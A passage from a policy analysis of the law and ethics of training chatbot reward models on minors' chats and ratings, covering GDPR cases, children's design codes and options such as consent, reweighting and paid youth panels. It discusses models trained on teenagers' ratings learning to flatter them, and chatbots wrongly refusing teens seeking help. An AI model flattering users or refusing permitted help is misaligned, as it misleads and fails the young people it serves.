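A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions. A company has to support a claim of anonymity with documents and tests against known attacks. A chat model trained to imitate the girl's conversation might repeat details from it. A reward model produces only a score, so a company may find it easier to show that nobody can recover her words. An attacker might still work out that her chat was in the data.

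The rules on anonymity leave a gap in the protection of minors because they protect people from exposure of their data but don't restrict how their ratings influence a model. A company could unlawfully train on minors' ratings, show that the resulting model is anonymous, and keep using what the model learned from their preferences. The regulator could still punish the original breach, and the EDPB's list of remedies includes erasing the model.

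The rules for the second situation affect a school that buys a homework tutor built on another company's model. If the school decides how the tutor uses personal data, it should ask the developer whether minors' chats were used in training and whether any regulator or court has found a breach. National law can add to these duties. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

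### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly over its training data and its lack of age checks. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had no system to check ages and keep out children under 13. OpenAI appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later, so it is risky to cite the decision as settled law without checking the judgment.

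The Garante also acted against Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. It ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to minors, and fined it €5 million in 2025. Luka said it excluded minors, but the Garante found that the company had no effective way to do so and had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing. The fine appears to stand. It does not settle whether companies can train on minors' chats, because the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

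In June 2024, Meta postponed a plan to train on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. That September, the Commission requested what became Opinion 28/2024. Meta then improved its notices and objection form, and began training in May 2025 under the Commission's supervision. That month, a court in Cologne refused in urgent proceedings to stop the training. The Commission issued no formal decision approving or forbidding the training, so there was none to appeal.

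Meta said it would leave out data from users under 18, which suggests that a very large company can exclude minors' accounts. Excluding those accounts would not remove all data about minors, because parents and friends also post about children. Similarly, a mother may use her own account to tell a chatbot about her daughter's quarrel.

The EDPB plans to issue more specific guidance on how the GDPR applies to children. It announced this in January 2026, according to CADE's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children’s data*, but does not appear to have adopted the guidance yet.

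### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part that delays deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Council and the Parliament must then negotiate a final text with the Commission.

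The Council's version would add an Article 88bis allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Many companies already do so, as Cornelißen notes, but the new article would make the practice more legally secure. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, argues that the text would go further and automatically treat AI companies' interests as more important than people's rights. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already exist. The ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from a federation of European teachers' unions, opposed an earlier leaked draft because it would let companies train on students' data.

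For minors, the key question is whether the final article keeps the balancing test and the reference to children from the Commission's original draft. If it does, a company would still have to show that its interests outweigh the girl's, but it would no longer have to argue about whether AI training can be a legitimate interest. If the article creates a presumption in favour of companies, as noyb fears, the girl would depend much more on her right to object.

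White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. Under that position, a company could not assume that removing the account number from a teenager's chat puts the chat outside the law. Until the negotiations end, companies have to apply the current definition.

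## Applying age-appropriate design codes

Even when a company has the permission that COPPA requires or a legal basis under the GDPR, an age-appropriate design code also requires it to consider minors' interests when designing online services they are likely to use. Suppose the 15-year-old turns on training herself and her mother approves. That could satisfy a consent rule, but under a design code the company would still have to consider whether training on her chat serves or harms young users, and whether it needs the whole conversation.

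### The UK Children's Code

The United Kingdom had the first such code, set out in *Age appropriate design* (2022) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. Companies have had to conform to the code's 15 standards since September 2021. The code covers services that under-18s are likely to use, even if not aimed at them, so it applies to a general chatbot open to teenagers.

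The code explains how existing data protection law applies to children, and breaking one of its standards is not automatically illegal. But the ICO and the courts must take it into account, and a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly.

#### The training setting

Settings must give children high privacy by default unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a different default. The company may collect and keep only the minimum data it needs for the parts of the service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged". A chatbot can answer a child without training on her chat. Together, these standards suggest that training on children's chats should be off by default.

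OpenAI lists the setting as on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If that default applies in the UK, the company would need a compelling reason for it. A general wish to improve its models would hardly be enough, since almost any online service could say the same. If the reason were to serve teenagers better, the company would have to explain, as under the GDPR, why volunteers could not supply the data.

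Children must also have separate choices over separate parts of a service. Gemini's Keep Activity setting is hard to reconcile with that requirement because it ties chat history to training.

A company can offer teenagers the option to turn training on, but it may not use design tricks to push them. A bright "Help improve our AI" button above a faint "Not now" would probably break this standard, as would asking again every week after a refusal. The ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children’s code* gives advice on data sharing that would also suit a training setting. It recommends that companies let users make a choice permanently or just once, and keep those choices when the software changes. Depending on the child's age and the risks, companies should also suggest talking to an adult first.

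If a company isn't sure which users are under 18, it can either establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk or apply the standards to everyone. A company with unreliable age prediction could therefore leave preference training off by default for adults too.

#### The thumbs button

The girl knowingly gives an opinion when she taps thumbs-up, so the company can argue that it needs her rating, the answer she rated and probably her question. It would have to justify taking anything more, such as the rest of the conversation or, in Google's case, other chats from the last 24 hours.

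The transparency standard requires a short explanation, in language suited to the child's age, at the point where use of their data begins, which for a rating means beside the button.

Asking for ratings also creates a problem with nudges when a rating overrides an opt-out. If the girl has turned training off, a message asking "Was this helpful?" encourages her to weaken her own protection. The company could solve this by counting her rating but leaving the conversation out of training. Another standard requires companies to uphold their own published policies. Given its promise to parents, OpenAI could also break that standard if it trained on a teenager's rated chat after a parent had opted out.

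#### What the ratings teach the model

Companies may not use children's data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", and this standard bears on whether minors' ratings should help decide what counts as a good answer. Because harm must be "shown", the ICO would struggle to use the standard against all training on minors' ratings without an experiment that isolates their effect. A company would be in a much weaker position if its own tests found that those ratings made its model flatter teenagers, and the teenagers' consent would not help it.

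Under the best-interests standard, children's interests must be a primary consideration, though not the only one, in the design of the service. The standard applies even without proof of harm. It can favour using minors' data if leaving it out would give teenagers worse answers. The code also allows processing that protects children from online harms, provided it is fair, proportionate and lawful, so a safety classifier needs its own assessment.

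### What an impact assessment would have to say

In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a company sets out in writing how it plans to use data, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. The Children's Code requires a DPIA that takes account of children's differing ages and needs. For a thumbs button that sends the whole conversation to training, the DPIA might cover the following points.

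| Part of the assessment | What the company would have to explain |
|---|---|
| The use | What one tap sends, who may read it, how long the company keeps it, and whether it trains a reward model, supplies prompts or helps choose a release |
| The need | Why the rated answer alone, or adults' ratings, would not be enough |
| Risks to the user | How likely it is that a reviewer recognises her or a model repeats her words, and how serious that would be at 13 and at 17 |
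| Risks to others | What happens to her friend's messages, and whether the ratings make answers to other teenagers more flattering |
| Safeguards | For example, taking only the rated exchange, honouring opt-outs and testing the model with and without minors' ratings |
| Remaining risk | Why it is acceptable, or, if it is still high, that the company will consult the ICO before it starts |

A safeguard can create a new risk. A child may decide not to report a frightening answer if she sees a warning beside the thumbs-down button that people may read the whole chat. The company could offer a separate report button and use those reports only for safety.

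#### The My AI inquiry

The ICO investigated My AI, the chatbot Snap built into Snapchat, and closely examined its DPIA. Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Other decisions*. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023.

The ICO opened its investigation in June and issued a preliminary notice in October. In *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO said it had provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly those to 13- to 17-year-olds. It also alleged that Snap should have consulted it first. The law firm Anthony Collins adds in *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry* that Snap had produced four versions of its risk assessment, the first only three days before launch. Even the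 fourth rated the risks in a brief table without explaining how Snap had judged their likelihood or severity.

Snap then revised the assessment. In its final decision in May 2024, the ICO (2024) concluded that the 22 November 2023 version met the legal requirements and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. The ICO therefore had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that My AI remained under scrutiny for its compliance with other parts of the law.

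The decision doesn't approve training on teenagers' chats, because the case was about how well Snap had assessed and documented the risks. It does suggest that a company could not simply declare its thumbs button low risk. The case ended with a corrected assessment almost nine months after launch. A similar delay could do more lasting damage if a company were training on minors' ratings, since correcting the assessment wouldn't remove what a model had already learned.

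#### The duty added in 2025

Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put part of the code's approach into the UK GDPR. It has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath's table of start dates, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Services that children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters". These include how best to protect and support children using the service, and the fact that their data merits specific protection, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Mondaq adds that companies must consider how children's needs differ by age and stage of development.

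The duty applies to the design of a training setting or a thumbs button, but it doesn't ban training or set a default, so a company could comply and still use some minors' data. The company would find it harder to defend a design that treated a 13-year-old exactly like an adult, or one that gave 13- and 17-year-olds the same explanation without considering whether both would understand it.

### California and the free-speech challenge

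California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, also for under-18s. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued, and a federal court blocked the law before it took effect. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the law's impact assessment requirement. According to NetChoice, the court reasoned that the requirement probably violates the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. The trial court blocked the law again in March 2025.

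The appeals court issued its latest ruling on 12 March 2026. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court found that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for blocking the law's definition of covered services or its age-estimation rule, but agreed that the challenged limits on data use and the ban on manipulative design were probably too vague. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the ruling revived the requirement for protective default privacy settings. The case then returned to the trial court. The state had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case, so the revived parts may remain unenforceable for some time.

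The UK code combines default settings with limits on data use, but the ruling treats them separately. California may be able to require that the training setting be off by default for teenagers. For now, it can't enforce the challenged limits on how companies use teenagers' data, including the test of whether a use is materially detrimental to a child's wellbeing.

#### The objection and the reply

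NetChoice argues that the law makes websites act as "roving online censors". A company that faces penalties if its service harms children may play it safe by removing lawful material for all users. Vague terms make this worse because the company can't tell what is allowed. The argument has some force for preference training. If a state banned training that was "detrimental" to teenagers, it would have to judge which answers harm them, and people disagree about questions such as how frankly a chatbot should discuss sex.

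A rule that keeps minors' chats out of training by default requires no such judgment. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, welcomed the 2024 ruling against the provisions that burdened speech. But its *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* also stresses the court's point that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

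Supporters of the law think California could repair the rest. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that legislators could remove the vague words and keep the limits on collecting and using data. The privacy group says the phrase "best interests of children" would be easy to drop because it appears only in exceptions. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) also sees the decision as a guide for drafting. She advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California.

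A law revised to set precise rules on defaults and unnecessary data might survive a court challenge. Those rules would protect the girl's privacy, but they would not address whether her rating makes the model better or worse for other teenagers.

#### Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska

Maryland's design code has been in force since October 2024. It uses a best-interests test and requires impact assessments, so it is open to the arguments that succeeded in California. NetChoice has challenged it too. Nebraska's law took effect in January 2026, and Vermont's will follow on 1 January 2027. EPIC says these two laws avoid the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague. None of the three states is in the Ninth Circuit, so courts there do not have to follow its rulings.

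All three laws protect people under 18 and restrict the collection of data that a service doesn't need. A company that trained on minors' chats by default would therefore face much the same difficulty as it would under New York's Child Data Protection Act.

### Australia's draft code

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, must register a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. On 1 December, the OAIC's *Children’s Online Privacy Code* page still listed registration as a future step. The best guide to the code's contents is therefore the consultation draft that the OAIC published in March, *Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), though the final version may differ. The draft covers social media, messaging and a broad category of other internet services that probably includes chatbots.

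Under the draft, a company may by default use only the data strictly necessary to provide its service. The OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) gives improving a service as an example of a use that would not generally qualify. The example concerns a messaging app and the draft does not mention AI training, but preference training is hard to distinguish from service improvement. Companies would have to apply the defaults to existing accounts as well as new ones.

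#### Secondary use

Using the girl's question to train a model is a secondary use, because the company collected it to answer her. The draft would allow this only with consent and only if it is consistent with the child's best interests. Australian privacy law normally also allows some related uses that a person would reasonably expect. The draft removes that option for children, so a company could not argue that teenagers know chatbots learn from their chats.

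From age 15, minors could give this consent themselves, so the girl could decide for herself. A control that only her mother could change, like OpenAI's for linked accounts, would conflict with the draft. If her 11-year-old brother tried to turn training on, the company would first need his agreement to the training and to contacting a parent, and then the parent's consent.

A company could not combine several purposes in one request for consent or refuse service to a child who said no to training. Consent would last for at most 12 months. The OAIC gives the example of a person who enters a prize draw. Entering shows that they agree to the use of their contact details for the draw, but not for marketing. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up would not count as consent to training.

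Children could also ask a company to destroy their data, and removing their names from it would not be enough. The draft has no rule for models already trained on the data.

#### Objections to the draft

Allens' *Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), a law firm's analysis, objects that companies have no clear way to assess a child's best interests. It also warns that the strict defaults would effectively ban personalisation and recommendations on children's accounts. The OAIC's explanation does list factors for assessing best interests, including effects on a child's emotional and social development and ability to form and express views. Those would cover a model that encourages teenagers to think they are always right. But the OAIC accepts that companies can pursue commercial interests compatible with children's interests, so a company could argue that training benefits its young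 users as a group. The rule on defaults is much clearer than the best-interests test, because a child could turn personalisation on and leave training off.

Canada's privacy commissioner published a children's code in October 2026 that also favours opt-in consent and privacy-first defaults (Kervin, 2026, *Canada launches Children’s Privacy Code for stronger protections*). The code is guidance on existing law and creates no new legal duties, according to the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026).

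The table compares the codes as they stood in early December 2026. None of them mentions AI training, so a regulator would have to apply their general rules to it.

| Code | Services covered | Protects | Default | How it could cover AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, in force | Online services that children are likely to use | Under-18s | High privacy unless there is a compelling reason | Through the rules on defaults, minimum data and harmful uses |
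| California, partly blocked | Online services that children are likely to use | Under-18s | High privacy, if the state can enforce the revived rule | Mainly through the default, while the challenged limits on data use remain blocked |
| Maryland, in force; Nebraska, in force; Vermont, from January 2027 | Online services used by minors, with differing thresholds and exemptions | Under-18s | Protective settings, with differing details | Through limits on unnecessary data |
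| Australia, draft | Social media, messaging and other internet services that children are likely to use or that mainly concern their activities | Under-18s; consent from 15 | Only strictly necessary data | Through the default against service improvement and the rules on secondary use |

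## Choosing whether to admit chats, ratings, both or neither

Laws and design codes mostly limit what a company may take from minors without permission. A company that has permission, or can get it, still has to decide whether to use minors' chats and ratings in preference training. It can use a chat without its rating, but it can hardly use a rating without the chat, because a thumbs-up is useless for training a reward model without the answer it refers to. An argument against using minors' conversations therefore also counts against training on their ratings, but an argument against using the ratings doesn't rule out other uses of the conversations.

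The company has at least seven options. The table shows what each would mean for the 15-year-old who quarrelled with her friend and gave the flattering answer a thumbs-up.

| Option | What the company does with her chat and rating | Whose judgment the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude everything | Keeps both out of training | Adults' |
| Safety classifiers only | Has adults label the chat for signs of danger, and discards the rating | Adults', about safety only |
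| Prompts with adult labels | Removes names, has annotators or an AI grader judge the answers, and discards the rating | Trained adults', or that of whoever wrote the grader's principles |
| Consent from teenager and parent | Uses both if she and her mother agree | Hers |
| Capped or reweighted ratings | Uses both, but counts her rating for less | Hers, at a discount |
| Separate reward model | Uses both, but only to train a model for teenagers | Hers and other minors' |
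| Paid youth panel | Leaves both alone and shows paid teenagers an invented quarrel | The panel's |

### The case for letting minors' data in

A model tuned only on adults' judgments may misread teenagers or wrongly refuse to help them. *CR4T* (2026), which proposes rewriting unsuitable answers to adolescents, argues that refusals may discourage them from seeking help and cut them off in emotionally sensitive conversations. A 14-year-old who writes that she hates her body and gets a stock refusal may not ask anyone else. Adults' ratings of their own chats would rarely reveal this problem, because adults rarely write such a message the way a 14-year-old would.

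Real chats also reveal problems that adults hadn't thought of. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) read 344 conversations donated by 15 people aged 13 to 21, and had to add seven risks to a published list of 84 risks to young people using generative AI. Two of the seven are similar to the case of the girl's quarrel: AI giving relationship advice, and users relying too heavily on AI to interpret their relationships. If specialists in youth safety missed these risks until they read young people's chats, a company's annotators will probably miss some too.

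Both points support using minors' conversations, and neither requires their ratings. Three adult researchers labeled the chats in *YouthSafe*. To find wrongful refusals, a company could likewise ask adults familiar with teenagers to review the questions its model refused. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a poor guide, since users rarely give a refusal a thumbs-up, whether it was right or wrong.

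The best argument for ratings is that adults are guessing at what teenagers find clear, condescending or useful. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) introduces KIDBench, a child-safety benchmark whose overall preference judgments came from three people: an expecting parent, a parent and someone without children. Three annotators also decided whether simulated follow-up questions were plausible for children aged 7 to 11. The researchers also consulted a child psychologist, who could still offer only an adult's view of what a nine-year-old would ask.

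Companies select annotators for qualities that may widen the gap between their preferences and those of minors. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose annotators with strong writing skills, expecting them to judge answers better. Skilled writers may favour a polished paragraph where a 13-year-old wants two plain sentences. Excluding minors' ratings lets adults' preferences stand in for teenagers', so it doesn't make the model neutral between them.

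#### The right to be heard

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The convention binds states, not companies, and the United States has not ratified it. But the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) tells states to ensure that digital service providers "actively engage with children" and consider their views when developing products. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and other international bodies, calls for children to take part in the design, development, deployment and review of AI models.

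A company could argue that collecting ratings from a million teenagers takes in the views of more children than any committee does, including shy ones and those whose parents would never enrol them in a study. UNICEF's older advice gives this argument some support. UNICEF Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Policy guidance on AI for children*, a summary of the 2021 guidance, recommends datasets that include a diversity of children's data. UNICEF's *AI for children* adds that children remain largely excluded from shaping the systems that affect them, especially in low-resource settings.

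Children can be heard without passive collection, though. The committee itself warns states that children's participation in online consultations should not lead to undue monitoring or data collection. It consulted 709 children in 28 countries for its comment. They knew they were giving their views on digital rights, and one asked for clarity about "what really happens with my data".

The girl who taps thumbs-up is reacting to one answer about one friend. Nobody has asked her how an AI model should treat 15-year-olds who are partly in the wrong. She can't give her reasons, and she never learns what the company did with her opinion. The Bradley–Terry formula also has no term for age or maturity, so it can't weight her view by them as Article 12 describes. The article supports consulting teenagers about how a model answers them, but it doesn't authorize a company to train on their chats. Excluding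 their data doesn't excuse the company from consulting them.

### The case for keeping it out

Consent is weak whether it comes from teenagers or their parents. Teenagers often face a training setting that is on by default, and many parents know too little about chatbots to judge it for them. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports surveys of internet users aged 12 to 17 and their parents or caregivers in ten countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38% of the children had used AI, but only 12% of the adults had. Parents who have never used a chatbot can give permission, but they will struggle to picture what their children type into it. The fieldwork ended by early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed, and it is probably smaller in the United States, where about half of adults use chatbots. This objection applies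 to both chats and ratings, because the company needs permission to use either.

Children's conversations with AI are often intimate. In those surveys, 11% of the children who used AI had asked it for advice about things that worried them, and in one country 21% had. Privacy International's *Beyond algorithms* relays UNICEF's warning that chatbots collect personal and intimate data under unclear policies on how the data is processed and how users can opt out. This is an objection to using conversations, because a reviewer could still read about the girl's friend if only her thumbs-up were discarded.

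Influence on a model is also hard to withdraw. At 20, the girl may think the frank answer was right, but deleting her chat would not undo her rating's effect on the model. Adults change their minds too, but presumably less between 40 and 45 than teenagers do between 15 and 20. She could recognise her own words if a model repeated them, but she could not identify the effect of her rating, because it changes answers given to strangers and repeats nothing she wrote.

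A further objection is that the company gets something valuable without paying for it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the 3,603 annotators hired for the Community Alignment dataset were paid $28 to $90 an hour. The girl gets no pay for her rating or for her question, which is useful as a prompt. Adult users aren't paid either, and both groups get a chatbot that is often free, but a 13-year-old is in a worse position to bargain and may not know that there is anything to bargain over. The ITU statement counts using children's data to train AI without consent as a form of commercial exploitation. On that view, the wrong is mainly the missing consent, which payment would not fix.

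The last objection applies only to ratings, which may reward answers that harm the person who gives them. The girl's thumbs-up favours the answer that makes her less likely to apologise. Adults also rate such answers highly, and the evidence that minors like them more is thin. But a model can often detect from a chat that the user is a teenager, and minors' ratings would train it to please teenagers in particular. Even if teenagers like flattery no more than adults do, a company would have reason not to train on their ratings, because doing so could help its model exploit that liking.

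### Using chats without ratings

Training a safety classifier is the narrowest use of minors' chats, and Yu and colleagues collected theirs carefully. They explained the study to parents, obtained their consent on a video call and confirmed it by email, then asked the teenagers for theirs. In one-to-one sessions, each participant exported their chat history, chose which parts to share and received a $15 gift card. The team removed identifying details, split the chats into 3,999 short exchanges and labeled 918 of them unsafe. They filled gaps in coverage with synthetic conversations, which make up about two-thirds of the final dataset.

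They then measured how well safety filters detected the risks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of risky exchanges a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Existing filters scored between 0.09 and 0.73, and the team's own classifier scored 0.88. The comparison favors the new classifier because the team trained it using the same list of risks that the test used. Still, OpenAI's moderation tool scored lowest, which suggests that a general filter can miss most of what worries specialists in youth safety.

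The gift cards cost $225, or about 65 cents a conversation, not counting the researchers' time. At that rate, a collection a hundred times larger would cost $22,500 in gift cards. A company could easily afford that, so it can't easily argue that building a safety classifier requires using every teenager's chats by default.

A developer could even do without minors' chats. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released written policies that serve as instructions for a safety model. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on them. This method is more private than training on chats, but it covers only the problems that adults thought to write down. None of the six policies deals mainly with emotional reliance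 on a chatbot, and everyone.ai wrote an additional policy on that subject.

The broader use would keep teenagers' questions as prompts and have adults judge the answers. The model would then learn from the girl's problem without learning from her wish to be told she was right. Her writing style might still influence the model a little, as Meta's team found with emojis.

Adult labels bring their own errors. An annotator working from *YouthSafe*'s list might mark down both answers to the girl because each gives relationship advice, even though she needed advice. Adults also disagree with one another. In KIDBench, three annotators from each country judged the same 50 pairs of answers for cultural fit, and disagreement within countries was common enough to rule out a single standard for each. Anyone who delegates the choice to "trained adults" still has to specify which adults and what they should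 be trained to do.

### Rules written by adults

Written principles answer that question openly. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, a part of the company's written rules for its models that applies to users aged 13 to 17. They rest on four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
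- treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- set clear expectations.

An AI grader could apply these to the girl's two answers. The commitment to offline relationships favours the frank one, which sends her back to her friend with something to say. The commitment to treating teenagers as teenagers allows frankness but not a lecture. The wording matters a great deal, though, because a grader told to be supportive might pick the flattering answer, as happened with the grading rules that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

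#### How OpenAI made the principles

OpenAI says it drew on developmental science and showed the principles in advance to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association (APA), which reviewed an early draft. The announcement names no teenagers among the people consulted. OpenAI's later *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes a meeting earlier that year that included youth representatives, and a plan to bring together teenagers, families and clinicians so that the work is "not based on assumptions". Participants at the meeting discussed gaps in support for young people, but nothing in the account suggests that the youth representatives could change the rules.

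In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the principles to say that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. In Kim and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the adolescents preferred a friend-like chatbot that told a student it was proud of them, a statement the new rule would probably forbid. Training on those adolescents' ratings would have pushed a model toward such statements. The adults who wrote the rule seem right about this, though they might not have thought to require the plain words and follow-up question that may also have appealed to the adolescents.

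The principles describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI has not said that the principles replace minors' ratings in training, so it may be using both.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product and found that most of the safeguards failed and that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend. The group called the product an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The findings don't establish the cause. One possibility is that training on what users like still teaches the model a friendly manner despite the rules. If so, a company that adopts principles for teenagers would also have to change the rewards used to train the model.

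### Asking the teenager and the parent

A company could use a minor's chat and rating only if the teenager and a parent both agree. A parent asked to approve a particular chat might want to read it first. It would be better for the parent to agree in general and for the teenager then to choose which chats to share, as the teenagers in *YouthSafe* did.

Few families might complete both steps. If, hypothetically, 30% of teenagers agreed and 40% of their parents did too, the company would have data from 12% of teenagers. Whatever the real share, they would not be a random sample. In Kim and colleagues' study, the adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the other one, and teenagers like them may be the least likely to ask a parent for consent. If so, requiring consent would change which teenagers the model learns from, as well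 as how many.

Consent also can't settle every question about using a rating. The girl and her mother can permit the company to use her conversation, but her rating affects the answers that other 15-year-olds receive, and they haven't agreed to anything. A separate tick-box for the rating would respect the girl's choice, but the company would still have to decide whether a thumbs-up from someone in the middle of a quarrel is a good label.

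### Changing the weight of minors' ratings

Suppose minors give a share q of the ratings and the company multiplies the weight of each by w. Their effective share becomes

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

In the earlier invented example, the ideal model flatters 31% of the time if it is trained only on adults' ratings and 62% if minors give 40% of the ratings. Counting each minor's rating as a quarter of an adult's lowers minors' effective share to 14% and the flattery rate to 42%.

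Reducing the weight of minors' ratings works worst on topics where minors give a large share of them. If minors give 60% of the ratings on quarrels between school friends, counting each at a quarter of an adult's rating still gives them an effective share of 27%, just enough in this example for the flattering answer to win. If minors gave all the ratings on a topic, the weight would cancel out. For the same reason, lowering the weight gives little protection against a model that recognises teenagers and answers them differently.

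Giving minors' ratings a lower weight also means training makes less use of what minors know. In the earlier school counsellor example, minors were 20% of readers and benefited greatly from an answer that adults slightly disliked. For that answer to win, each minor's rating would have to count more than four times as much as an adult's. No single weight works for both this example and the quarrel example. The company could choose a weight for each topic, but it would first have to decide which answer was better, and it could then train on that decision directly.

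A cap on ratings per user limits only the most active teenagers, and it would be sensible for adults too. Neither a cap nor a weight improves privacy, because the company still collects the chats.

#### A separate reward model

If minors' ratings trained only a model for teenagers, they could not make adults' answers more flattering. But that model would lose the moderating effect of adults' ratings. With the same invented preferences, a model trained on minors' ratings alone would flatter them 92% of the time, compared with 62% for a model trained on the shared pool.

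A separate reward model makes more sense if adult annotators label the answers and are told to judge each one for a teenage reader. ChatGPT for Teens already gives teenagers different rules and tools, although OpenAI did not mention a separate reward model in its announcement. The company would also need separate tests. OpenAI has begun publishing under-18 evaluations in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, but it does not name flattery as one of them.

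A separate chat model for teenagers is one of the most expensive options, because the company has to train, test and run a second model. It also depends on knowing which users are teenagers. If age prediction misclassifies a 16-year-old as an adult, that user gets the adult model, and an adult misclassified as a teenager adds ratings to the teenagers' pool.

### Paying teenagers to judge answers

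UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* sets ten requirements, among them protecting children's data and including children. A paid panel can meet both, because its members know what they are taking part in and can judge invented conversations instead of handing over their own. *How to design AI for children* (Pauwels, 2021) reviews eight organisations that tried out UNICEF's earlier guidance, and its first lesson is to involve young users, their parents and local communities.

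Adolescents have already worked as annotators on a closely related subject. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. Five were adolescents, and the others were parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts. After training on social influence, they all looked for 20 influence techniques and recorded the influencer's intentions, the target's reaction and the possible consequences.

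Each person in the study labeled more than 200 dialogues over four weeks, at roughly six minutes each, for a total of more than 20 hours. That is a lot for someone with homework, though choosing between two answers would be quicker. Annotators agreed only weakly about which techniques they saw, with a score of about 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The work also changed how they described what they read, so a company that wants the reactions of ordinary teenagers should replace panel members regularly.

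How the team combined the labels for training matters even more. Each dialogue had five annotators, only one of them an adolescent. Under majority voting, a technique counted only if three of the five had marked it, so anything the adolescent noticed needed support from two adults. A youth panel set up this way would include teenagers but discard anything only they noticed. The company should keep the teenagers' judgments separate and ask for reasons when they differ from the adults'.

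#### What a panel would ask and cost

Panel members would judge a quarrel they aren't part of. This should reduce the pull of flattery if, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, people are most ready to reward agreement when they are in the dispute themselves. For each pair of answers, the company could ask which one the teenager would rather receive and which one would help a friend in that situation more. If most panel members chose different answers to these two questions about the girl's quarrel, the company would learn that the answer they prefer to receive isn't the one they think would help more, a difference that a thumbs-up can't record.

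The total cost of paying teenagers to compare answers would be small for a company that trains a leading model. If 200 teenagers each compared 100 pairs of answers and spent three minutes on each pair, they would produce 20,000 comparisons in 1,000 hours. At the rates that Community Alignment's annotators received, this work would cost $28,000 to $90,000, or $1.40 to $4.50 a comparison. The total would also include recruitment, parental consent, compliance with child labour rules, and supervision to keep 13-year-olds from spending hours reading about self-harm. OpenAI's 2022 reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, so 20,000 comparisons would be a meaningful contribution.

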